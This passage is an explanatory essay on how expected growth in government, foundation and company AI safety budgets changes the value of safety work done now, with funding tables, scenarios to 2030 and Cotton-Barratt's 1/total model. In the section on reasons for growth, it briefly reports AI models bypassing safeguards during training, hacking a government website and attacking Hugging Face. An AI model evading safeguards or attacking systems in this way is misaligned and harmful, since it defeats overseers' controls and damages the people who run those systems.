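# How expected growth in government and company AI safety funding affects the value of work done now

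## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI safety is the work of keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because a system pursues aims its makers never intended or because someone misuses or steals it. AI companies pay for safety teams. Governments fund research and run testing bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Foundations and private donors pay for independent research groups, training programmes and advocacy. A safety budget is what any one of these funders spends to make AI systems safe. It covers research on alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its makers intend), evaluations (tests of what a system can do and tends to do), security, and the prevention of misuse. Many people in the field expect these budgets to grow several times over as AI systems become more capable.

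A donor with $1 million believes that safety budgets will be ten times larger in a few years. She can give the money to a research team now, invest it and give it to researchers later, or give it now to a small policy group that tries to influence how the government spends its larger budget. A researcher faces much the same decision about years of work, and can join a company's safety team, a government institute, or a project that nobody funds yet. People have disagreed for over a decade about whether the coming money makes what donors and researchers do now matter less or more, partly because they use the same words for different comparisons.

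### The terms

Marginal value is the good that one more unit of money or labour does, given everything else that anyone spends on the problem, now or later. It is easy to confuse with average value. The entry *thinking at the margin* in the online glossary Effective Altruism Concepts gives the example of a field where 1,000 people have each produced 10 units of good and one more person would add 5. Someone deciding whether to join should expect to add 5 units, even though the average so far is 10.

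The usual reason for such a gap is diminishing returns. Each further unit of spending achieves less than the one before because people take the best opportunities first. *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of the Malaria Consortium, which first sends treatments to the regions where the disease is most common and medicine scarcest. Further donations pay for treatments in places with less malaria, where they save fewer lives. 80,000 Hours thinks it most plausible that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of resources produces about the same further progress, but it says very small fields, with fewer than about 100 people, can see increasing returns. Some people doubt that returns diminish in this area. The glossary's entry on *diminishing returns* cites Michael Dickens, who argued in 2016 that work on existential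 risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster) showed no detectable diminishing returns.

If returns do diminish, the estimated value of work done now depends on which spending is counted. For a problem that needs solving once, by some deadline, the relevant figure is the expected total, meaning all the resources, past and future, that the problem is likely to receive before anyone needs the solution. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) bases its analysis of AI safety on this quantity. Suppose a problem has received $50 million so far and will receive another $950 million before the deadline. A donor who gives today is adding to a billion-dollar effort, even though the problem looks neglected if only past spending is counted. The expected total is hard to use in practice because nobody can look up future spending. 80,000 Hours' *A framework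 for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores problems mainly by annual spending, and states that it has no general method for problems that will receive much more effort later.

Direct work is valued for the safety problem it solves itself. A researcher who finds a reliable way to detect when an AI system is hiding its abilities has done direct work. Steering work is valued for changing how much money people spend later, or what they spend it on. An official who persuades a ministry to put part of a new fund into that detection research has done steering work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) described "course setting", which means redirecting an effort that is heading the wrong way, and "growth", which means using labour today to bring in more labour later. Both are steering work. A project can be both direct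 and steering work. Ord observed that early research might solve little and still give a subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream scientists, in which case most of the research's value would come from steering.

Displacement, which economists call crowding out, happens when spending by one party leads another to spend less on the same thing. The essay *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* (2026) describes one way this can happen. A company has commercial reasons to train its models not to take harmful actions, since harm brings lawsuits, regulation and a damaged brand. If a donor pays an outside group to develop the same training method, the company saves the expense and can put the money into making its models more capable. Crowding in is the reverse, when spending by one party leads another to spend more. For example, a donor might pay for the first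 year of a testing group whose results then persuade a government to fund it at ten times the size. Steering work often aims at crowding in, but it can also mean moving a fixed budget from a minor problem to a serious one, which doesn't increase total spending.

### Three comparisons

Someone who asks how future budgets affect the value of present work may want to compare what a unit of work done now achieves if budgets grow with what it would achieve if they did not. The donor cannot choose whether budgets grow, so this comparison does not help her decide when to give. It does help her decide whether to give her million to AI safety or to another cause, such as malaria.

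Or she may have settled on AI safety and want to compare giving now with giving later. The answer is naturally expressed as an exchange rate, the number of later dollars needed to match one dollar today. In *Why Now Matters* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that was among the first to work on AI alignment, said it would very likely prefer $10 million immediately to $20 million in five years. The post was a fundraising appeal, so the ratio deserves some suspicion.

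The remaining comparison is between two kinds of present work. Here the donor will spend the million this year either way, and has to choose between the research team and the policy group.

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers can move in opposite directions. Suppose the research team would use the million to build a test that detects hidden abilities in AI systems. The test is worth 10 units of good if it is available from this year, but only 6 if it is available from three years from now, because companies will release several generations of systems without it.

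If budgets stay flat, nobody else will ever fund the team. A million given now is worth 10, and a million given in three years is worth 6. If budgets grow tenfold, a government will fund the team in three years whatever the donor does. Giving her million now brings the test forward three years, which is worth 4. It also frees a million of government money for the next project on its list, which is worth 1, so the gift is worth 5. If she waits three years, the team will already be funded and her million will go to that next project, which is worth 1. The policy group has almost nothing to influence if budgets stay flat and a great deal if they grow.

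| Use of $1 million | Value if budgets stay flat | Value if budgets grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Research team, now | 10 | 5 |
| Best research project available in three years | 6 | 1 |
| Policy group, now | 2 | 8 |

Growth has halved what the donor's million achieves if she gives it to the research team today. It has also made waiting look much worse, because a dollar given today used to achieve as much as fewer than two dollars given later, and now it achieves as much as five. So one person can say that the coming money makes research today less valuable, another can say that it makes funding research today urgent, and both can be right about the same grant. (If the government keeps the million it saves, the gift is worth 4 instead of 5, but the result is qualitatively the same.) Growth has also reversed the choice between giving to the research team and giving to the policy group today,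 because the policy group has gone from far behind to well ahead.

Actual exchange rates between work done now and work done later depend on more than growth. Ord stressed "nearsightedness", his term for the difficulty of seeing in advance which work will matter. This favours later work, because a team that waits three years may learn that its planned test was aimed at the wrong danger. High investment returns also favour later work. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* (2026) reports that the philosopher William MacAskill has advised large donors to invest now and do most of their giving during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI itself. It says a draft of his suggested giving about 5% of a large donor's current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and it proposes 30 to 50% instead. Both MacAskill and his critics expect far more wealth and far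 more capable AI.

One common argument for giving early is that a donation makes up a larger share of a charity's funding now than it would later. Jeff Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor who gives $100,000 this year instead of next provides about 9% of this year's funds, but would have provided only about 1% of next year's. This is a strong reason to give early if each year's money does its good separately. It is much weaker if the money goes into solving one problem once, since early and late dollars then add equally to the same total. 80,000 Hours illustrates the difference with another malaria example. Bed nets wear out after two years, so what counts is spending within each two-year period, while for a vaccine it is spending over the whole history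 of the research. In AI safety, testing each year's new systems resembles buying nets, and finding an alignment method that holds for systems far more capable than today's resembles the search for a vaccine. For the second kind of work, the case for giving early needs a reason other than shares of a year's funding. Kaufman gives one such reason, which is that organisations take time to grow.

### Three views, and the questions that divide them

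One view is that later money makes present work less valuable, because it raises total expected funding and will pay for much of what a donor could buy today. Another is that it makes present work more valuable, because a modest effort now can direct a large later budget towards better uses. A third is that expected money is a reason to spend sooner, because funding will be plentiful later but the organisations able to use it well must start growing now.

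A person could consistently accept all of these views. In reasoning about totals, Cotton-Barratt compares what a unit of work achieves with and without growth. Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders in the field, compares now with later in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It argues that money an organisation receives today is worth more than money arriving in two years, because hiring and planning take time. In 2015, MIRI argued both that new funders would probably make later donations less valuable and that early researchers could still influence the field's direction. The remaining disagreement is about how large these effects are, and answering four factual questions would settle much of it.

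Outside spending means safety spending by foundations, donors and independent groups. It may add to what companies spend or replace it. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* argues that commercially useful safety work has roughly zero value because companies would have done it anyway. If that is right, some direct work has already lost most of its value, even before budgets grow. If outside work instead leads companies to spend more, it is partly responsible for the growth in their budgets, and that growth is no reason to value the work less.

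The effect of new money depends on which problems it pays for, and a tenfold rise in safety budgets might barely change the expected total for a particular problem. In 2015, MIRI feared that the rising interest in AI would go into short-term projects, such as safer drones and driverless cars. It also thought that public money might go to the wrong places, as it believed had happened in nanotechnology. The less of the new money goes to a problem, the less it reduces the value of direct work on that problem, and the more there is for steering work to correct.

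The field's absorptive capacity is how fast it can turn money into useful work. If a tenfold budget mostly produces unfilled posts and hurried grants for its first few years, less work will get done than the expected dollar total suggests, and direct work today keeps more of its value. Money that helps an organisation grow before the large budgets arrive also becomes more valuable. If new teams can form within months, or if AI systems can do much of the research themselves, an early start is less valuable.

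The case for steering rests on the claim that small early efforts determine what large funders do later. *We Need Unhobbled Donors* (2026), an essay urging individual donors to give quickly, predicts that the largest new funders will at first choose from existing organisations, so anyone who funds a new group now helps determine which organisations those funders can expand. In 2015, MIRI made a similar forecast about research agendas. Enough money has entered the field since 2015 to check whether it went to the work early researchers recommended, and whether it would have gone there without them.

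## How much is spent on AI safety and how far it is expected to grow

All three views are based on the assumption that safety budgets will grow several times over. This growth has already begun among the large foundations, which together expect to commit more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The British government announced a large increase in October 2026, while the US government's testing body has had the same budget for three years. AI companies don't publish their safety budgets, so outsiders have to estimate them from indirect signs.

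Figures for AI safety spending are hard to add up because spenders count different things. Foundations often report commitments, so a two-year grant appears in full in the year they approve it, while a government budget usually covers a single year. Some figures cover only research on alignment and related risks from advanced AI, and others also include biosecurity and defence against hackers.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, cites a Centre for Effective Altruism estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. It also cites Toby Ord's estimate of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The survey's own chart shows giving by the major funds rising by about $13 million a year on average. The survey counts only work on risks from advanced AI and leaves out privacy, fairness and disinformation. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved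 an initial grant of $10 million, more than the estimate for the whole field in 2017, for one new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

### Governments

DSIT, the science and technology department that funds AISI, gives the institute £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years (DSIT, 2025). It describes the money as enough to "maintain current operations". The four later years add up to £240 million. Mint reports that AISI got this amount from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, which could be misread as two separate sums.

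In October 2025 the British government planned a small cut to AISI's budget, followed by a four-year freeze. General austerity doesn't explain this, since DSIT's research budget was growing faster than inflation and the government also planned to more than double the budget of ARIA, a public agency for high-risk research.

The plan changed after a year, when the government promised AISI an additional £120 million in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) without stating the period. The same release spreads new money for the AI Economics Institute over three years. If AISI's addition covers the three years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, AISI will have £100 million a year instead of £60 million, an increase of two thirds. If AISI has to spend it all in one year, its budget will triple and then fall back.

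AISI's additional £120 million is part of a package of over £415 million for AI security, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026) by techUK, the trade association for British technology firms. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists another £40 million for a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps).

CAISI is much smaller. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. AISI's £66 million is worth about $89 million, or nine times CAISI's budget, at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (£120 million to $161 million). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a ratio of almost six, presumably from different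 figures, and says AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff.

| Item | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025/26 | £66m | One year's budget for testing and research |
| AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30, as planned in October 2025 | £60m a year (£240m in total) | The cost of maintaining current operations |
| AISI, addition of October 2026 | £120m, no period given | Testing, research and technical standards |
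| UK National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | £100m for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, £65m for surveillance and medical countermeasures |
| UK National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI tools that find weaknesses in critical infrastructure |
| UK National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60m | Cyber defences that use AI agents |
| UK National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigating and responding to incidents with rogue agents |
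| CAISI, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10m a year | The whole budget of the US testing body |
| CAISI, under a House bill | $20m a year | A proposal, not money granted |

The House bill would write CAISI into law. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million a year. According to FedScoop, he offered an amendment for that amount and then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Even the $20 million would depend on a separate spending bill. The fiscal 2027 bill for the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, was still a draft before the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) on 12 November.

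The US government also funds AI safety outside CAISI. The National Science Foundation announced $20 million of safety research grants for 2023 and 2024, a quarter of it from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2026 the foundation and DARPA, the military research agency, invited universities to apply for awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), control and robustness. These sums are small compared with public spending on AI in general. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* puts US government contracts and grants for AI at about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, an average of $1.7 billion a year. CAISI's budget is 0.6% of that yearly average.

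### Foundations

Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and that it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude its biosecurity grants, which total more than $150 million so far in 2026.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest by the small grant-making platform Manifund, gives a different 2025 total for Coefficient, $409 million. Manifund added up the public grant lists of two Coefficient funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks more broadly. The total includes $85 million from the second fund, which may not all be for AI. The table below uses Coefficient's own figures for Coefficient and Manifund's for everyone else.

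| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | Commitments to technical safety, security and building up the field |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Money it directs for large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The 2026 figure is a ceiling for all its focus areas, which include animal welfare |
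| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Money it mobilises from a group of donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommended grants, most of them on risks from AI |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | First round of a new joint fund |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Manifund's estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | AI safety programmes only |
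| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Small grants and career grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | One year's part of a €50m pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Donations through its platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1m | $4m | Early-stage grants, including those of its predecessor |

The columns add up to about $510 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, which is 3.6 times as much. For comparison, the AI safety grants in Manifund's database, which goes back to 2007, total $3.5 billion.

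Several of the 2026 entries are doubtful. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Astralis had mobilised a little over $60 million by August. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November. Without these three and Macroscopic, the remaining funders' total still rises from about $420 million to $1.2 billion.

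This funding depends on very few people. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and is among the funders of Lightcone Commons. If one or two donors changed their minds, that could undo much of the increase.

The totals also contain some double counting, because funders give to one another. For instance, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to matter much overall.

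The gap between commitments and spending is larger. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical research group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI. Together these grants commit about $138 million but fund only about $58 million of spending a year. If other large grants run for similar periods, safety groups will spend well under $1.85 billion in 2026, and part of the 2026 commitments will pay for work in 2027 and 2028.

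### Companies

The companies may already spend more on safety than the foundations do, or much less. Because the companies' safety budgets are not available, researchers and journalists have tried several other measures of spending.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that the companies' safety teams would cost $32 million a year if they were nonprofits, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It assumed teams of 5 to 20 people for DeepMind and OpenAI, 10 to 40 for Anthropic, and 5 to 15 for the smaller company Conjecture. It multiplied each team's assumed size by the median salary, then doubled the result to cover overheads. The doubling was a compromise between the ratios at two nonprofits, whose tax returns showed total expenses at 1.6 and 3.3 times wages.

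That estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The survey called it conservative because companies probably spend far more than nonprofits on computing power. Computing has since become a much larger expense. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026). Nobody outside the company knows how much of that computing its safety researchers use.

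*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) counted publications instead, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title how likely the work was to be about safety, making AI more capable, or something else. The study then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how the safety share changed over time. The share rose for OpenAI, rose slightly for DeepMind and fell clearly for Anthropic.

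The fall at Anthropic surprised the study's author, and it may not reflect any change in effort. Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research on a separate site that the count left out, and it had more product news to post as its products became popular. The comparison between companies is weaker still. DeepMind's safety share is lowered by its many publications on biology, weather and other sciences, which have little to do with its most advanced language models. All three companies also keep most research that improves those models secret, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their work. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, which is little evidence for a trend.

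A headcount avoids some of these problems. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people who work on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred. She described investment in safety roles as a rounding error next to the money that goes into more powerful systems. She calls her estimate rough, and any headcount depends on who qualifies. An engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another. Headcounts also leave out spending on computing.

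| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Team size times cost per employee, early estimate | $32m a year for four companies | Guessed team sizes and little computing |
| Safety's share of publications, to 2025 | Rising at OpenAI and DeepMind, falling at Anthropic | Companies publish little of their most valuable research |
| Headcount, March 2026 | One transatlantic flight | Unclear who counts, and no computing |

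Companies do publish what they give to outsiders. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up a safety fund of more than $10 million. Manifund reports that the fund now appears to be winding down. In December 2023 OpenAI announced another $10 million in research grants. More recent gifts are larger but in kind. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, and Nvidia has promised $250 million of computing over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. These are the companies' own valuations, and the credits and computing probably cost them less to provide. Gifts to outsiders also don't show what a company spends on its own safety teams.

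### Reasons to expect growth

The simplest reason to expect company safety budgets to grow is that research budgets are growing very fast. If a company spends a steady share of its research budget on safety, its safety spending grows at the same rate, even if no one decides that safety matters more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include the cost of running models for customers, but research computing has very likely grown quickly too.

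Safety's share of spending may not stay constant. Most of the new money buys computing, and a safety team that mainly needs more researchers may not be able to use several times more computing each year. Safety's share would then fall even as its budget rose. But safety researchers who test and retrain the largest models need computing roughly in line with the size of those models, which would keep the share up. The publication count is too weak as evidence to show which effect is stronger.

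Laws also push companies to spend on safety. According to Stanford HAI, in 2025 the European Union began to require providers of general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce risks, and California passed a law requiring large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. These laws don't specify how much companies must spend, so their effect on budgets depends on how much work the assessments and audits take. That work probably depends more on the number and complexity of the models a company releases than on its total research spending. A company that releases four major models a year has four to assess, whether it spends $1 billion or $100 billion on research. The laws therefore require some safety spending, but they are unlikely to make safety budgets grow as fast as research budgets.

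Governments have mostly increased funding in response to alarm. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report, links the British package to recent security incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. On 22 October, two days before the British announcement, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The PHP shutdowns came too late to have shaped a package of this size, and techUK had already asked for more money for AISI in its budget submission. Still, a year of incidents is the most obvious difference between the freeze of October 2025 and the increase of October 2026.

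In the United States, alarm about AI has so far led to political support for more safety funding but not to the funding itself. Obernolte argued for a larger CAISI in the same week that OpenAI disclosed a cyberattack by one of its models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The president's science adviser agreed at that hearing that CAISI could use more resources, and the leading Democrat on the committee said she would have backed the $100 million. CAISI's budget remained $10 million. The administration's actions may be a bigger problem for CAISI than its budget. Transformer reports that the administration removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026 and in June stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

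The foundation Coefficient is planning for a possible surge in philanthropic money from new donors, including Anthropic staff, but says it is unclear how much will arrive and when.

### How well people have predicted these budgets

Funders' own projections have been inaccurate even a few months ahead, and recent errors have mostly been underestimates. DSIT's table ran to 2029/30, but the Treasury made it out of date within a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated $14 million to $28 million for its main 2026 round and recommended $63 million. Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026 expecting to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round, and by November it expected to distribute about $45 million. Projecting from the average rise of $13 million a year in the older survey's chart would have been even less accurate, since the foundations in the table above expect to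 add about a hundred times as much in 2026.

Funding can also fall short of what was announced. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that the money seems never to have materialised, and the announcement is gone from the fund's website. People who plan around future budgets should probably allow for spending to be half or double the forecast over a single year, and for far larger errors by 2030.

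### Three scenarios to 2030

Some arithmetic shows what would have to be true for company safety budgets to grow a lot or not at all. The starting values are assumptions, and the results are not forecasts.

Suppose the leading companies employ 400 people on safety and each costs $1 million a year, including computing, for a total of $400 million a year. The older survey used $400,000 to $600,000 per person for the three large companies, so the higher figure allows for better pay and more computing. Suppose also that the leading companies together spend $40 billion a year on research, which makes safety's share 1%. Anthropic alone now spends about $40 billion a year on computing, but some of this goes on serving customers. The 1% share is at least compatible with the older survey, whose guesses for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic imply that between 0.6% and 2.5% of their employees worked on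 safety.

Research spending cannot keep growing as fast as computing is growing now. Tripling every year until 2030 would multiply it by 81, to more than $3 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of the US economy. The table therefore uses two slower paths. If research spending doubles every year, it reaches $640 billion in 2030, more than twice the $286 billion that Stanford HAI gives for all private investment in AI in the US in 2025. If it grows by 50% a year, it reaches about $200 billion. Safety's share of research spending either stays at 1%, falls steadily to 0.5% by 2030, or rises steadily to 2% by 2030.

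| Safety's share of research spending in 2030 | Research doubles yearly: safety budget in 2030 | Research doubles yearly: total for 2026 to 2030 | Research grows 50% a year: safety budget in 2030 | Research grows 50% a year: total for 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by half, to 0.5% | $3.2bn | $7.3bn | $1.0bn | $3.4bn |
| Holds at 1% | $6.4bn | $12.4bn | $2.0bn | $5.3bn |
| Doubles, to 2% | $12.8bn | $21.8bn | $4.1bn | $8.7bn |

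Company safety budgets grow in every row, to between 2.5 and 32 times their present size. They would stay at $400 million only if safety's share fell to a fifth of its present level on the slower path, or to a sixteenth on the faster one. So someone can consistently expect companies to neglect safety more and more and still spend several times as much on it.

The dollar amounts are much less reliable than the growth rates. If safety's share today is 5% instead of 1%, every amount in the table is five times larger, but the growth rates are the same. The amounts matter for comparing company spending with foundation spending. On the slower path with a falling share, companies would spend $1.0 billion on safety in 2030, less than the foundations expect to commit in 2026. On the faster path with a rising share, companies would spend $12.8 billion, and donors would supply a small part of the total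 unless their own giving also grew several times.

If research spending doubles every year and safety's share of it stays constant, companies would spend $12.4 billion on safety over the five years to the end of 2030. They would spend more than half of that in 2030 and only $2.8 billion of it by the end of 2028. The amount of spending that could contribute to solving a safety problem therefore depends heavily on how soon the problem needs a solution.

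All of this assumes that the AI industry keeps growing. If investors lost confidence and research spending fell, company safety budgets would probably fall too, whatever share of that spending they make up. Some philanthropic funding would also shrink, since much of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, and gifts from Anthropic staff depend on the value of their stock.

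## The view that later money makes present work less valuable

Someone who holds this view might argue that a safety problem that needs solving only once will receive most of its money in the last few years before the deadline, from companies and governments far richer than today's donors. They will pay for the best research, including most of what a donor could fund now. Their researchers will also be able to study the dangerous systems or very similar ones. On this view, a gift today adds a little to a very large effort, when people know least about what that effort needs.

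This argument combines a claim about dilution with a claim about timing. The dilution claim is that a larger total of funded work makes every unit of work less valuable, whenever someone does it. A donor can't avoid this by waiting, because a dollar given later adds to the same total. The timing claim is that a unit of work does less good now than it would later, which could be true even if budgets never grew.

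### The 1/total rule

Dilution is easy to calculate if returns are logarithmic. Let x be the expected total, and let P be the chance that somebody solves the problem in time. Then

P = a + b × ln(x)

where a and b are constants and ln is the natural logarithm. Each doubling of x adds the same amount to P, namely b × ln(2). The value of one more unit is the slope of this curve, which is b/x. If the expected total is ten times larger, a marginal unit is worth a tenth as much.

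For example, suppose each doubling of total funding adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success. If the problem will receive $1 billion in total, another $1 million adds about 0.007 percentage points. If it will receive $10 billion, the same $1 million adds about 0.0007. The formula can only hold over a limited range, since a probability can't exceed 100%.

The history of AI safety funding shows how large the effect can be. A donor in 2017 who expected AI safety spending to stay at about $9 million a year until 2035 would have predicted a total of about $170 million for the period. The grants in Manifund's database already total $3.5 billion, about twenty times as much, excluding what companies spend on their own teams. By the 1/total rule, her donation did at most a twentieth of the direct good she would have calculated. This assumes that all the money went to the problem she cared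 about and that early donors like her did not help cause the growth.

### Why an unknown difficulty suggests a logarithm

Returns to research could follow many curves other than a logarithmic one. Cotton-Barratt chose the logarithm because nobody knows how difficult these problems are, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

Suppose researchers will solve a problem once total spending reaches an unknown threshold between $100 million and $1 trillion. That range spans four tenfold steps, and someone with no further information might give each step a 25% chance of containing the threshold. A total of $1 billion then gives a 25% chance of success, $10 billion gives 50%, and $100 billion gives 75%. Going from $1 billion to $10 billion costs $9 billion and adds 25 percentage points. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion adds the same amount but costs $90 billion, so each dollar is a tenth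 as likely to be the one that reaches the threshold. This is the 1/total rule again, and here it follows from the equal chances alone, without assuming that anyone picks the best projects first.

Cotton-Barratt left the width of the range out of the simple version of his model because it matters surprisingly little. If the threshold could lie anywhere across eight orders of magnitude instead of four, the chance of it lying in any one of them would fall from 25% to 12.5%, and a marginal dollar would be worth half as much at any given total.

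The assumption of equal chances is easier to dispute. Someone who thinks alignment is probably very hard might give a 10% chance to a threshold between $1 billion and $10 billion but a 60% chance to one between $10 billion and $100 billion. On those estimates, an average dollar in the higher range is worth 60% of an average dollar in the lower range, rather than the 10% implied by equal chances. Growth would make a marginal dollar more valuable only if the higher range were more than ten times as likely as the lower one. So a larger total probably reduces the value of a marginal unit, but the reduction could be much smaller than the rule implies.

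People who try to judge how hard alignment is tend to think in orders of magnitude. *How hard a problem is alignment* starts from a scale of difficulty by Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, on which one mark is "Steam Engine". The essay takes this to mean the work of making steam engines safe, and uses a language model to estimate how much work that took between about 1700 and the development of thermodynamics. Someone can use such a scale and still put most of the probability near one mark, in which case the logarithm describes their beliefs poorly. Cotton-Barratt recommends that anyone with a better idea of a problem's difficulty model it directly. He also warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his conclusions. For instance, a tenfold increase in the total would reduce marginal value to 32% of its old level if marginal value were inversely proportional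 to the square root of the total, and to 1% if it were inversely proportional to the square.

### Early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt used the rule in 2015 to compare two kinds of present work. One kind prepares for roughly human-level AI that arrives within 20 years (S, for "soon"), and the other for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L, for "later"). The value of a unit of work on either problem is the chance that people will face the problem, p, times the chance that the extra unit solves it. By the 1/total rule, the chance that the extra unit solves it is proportional to n/r. Here r is the total that the problem will receive before anyone needs the solution, with each unit of work weighted by its relevance, and n is the relevance of a unit of work done now. Dividing the value of work on S by the value of work on L gives

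v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

He then asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to estimate each ratio.

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | The chance of early AI with the chance of late AI | Eight, after a discussion, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | How relevant present work is to each problem | Five, without discussion: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
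| r(L)/r(S) | The total resources each problem will receive | Five, without discussion: 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Although his colleagues thought late AI more than four times as likely as early AI, on these figures extra work on early AI does about three times as much direct good. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the factor of 10. If AI comes late, many more people will have decades to work on its safety, so a unit of work done in 2015 hardly changes the total.

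The model supports the view only for problems that the later money will reach in time. In the model, that money makes present work on late AI less valuable, and so favours present work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt mainly concluded that people should, other things equal, prefer to work earlier and on risks that might come early. He suspected that most people were doing the opposite. Someone who correctly gives early AI a 1% chance and spends twenty years preparing for it will probably look foolish afterwards, and few people want to take that risk.

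The same reasoning applies to much shorter periods. In the earlier scenario where company research spending doubles every year and safety's share of it stays constant, companies will have spent 4.4 times as much on safety by the end of 2030 as by the end of 2028. If this were the only safety funding, a dollar would do 4.4 times as much for a problem that needs a solution by the end of 2028 as for an equally likely and equally hard problem that needs one by the end of 2030.

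The figure of 3.3 is weak evidence because it rests on the guesses of five to eight people who worked at the same institute. Their estimates of the resource ratio differ by a factor of 21. With the other two ratios at their medians, the lowest estimate reduces the figure to 0.46, which would make work on late AI about twice as valuable, and the highest raises it to 9.9. Using the lowest estimates of all three ratios gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could reverse the conclusion.

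The estimates are also out of date. His early period runs to 2035, so it includes the large budgets that people now expect, and the total for early AI will probably be much larger than his colleagues imagined. That would reduce the resource ratio, though many people would now also raise the probability ratio. He called the 20-year cut-off somewhat arbitrary, and a much earlier one would probably be better for using the model today.

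The model also assumes that extra work leaves the amount of other work unchanged. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe this, and he built a second model in which present work attracts more work later. Neither model allows for the possibility that extra work displaces other work.

### Nearsightedness

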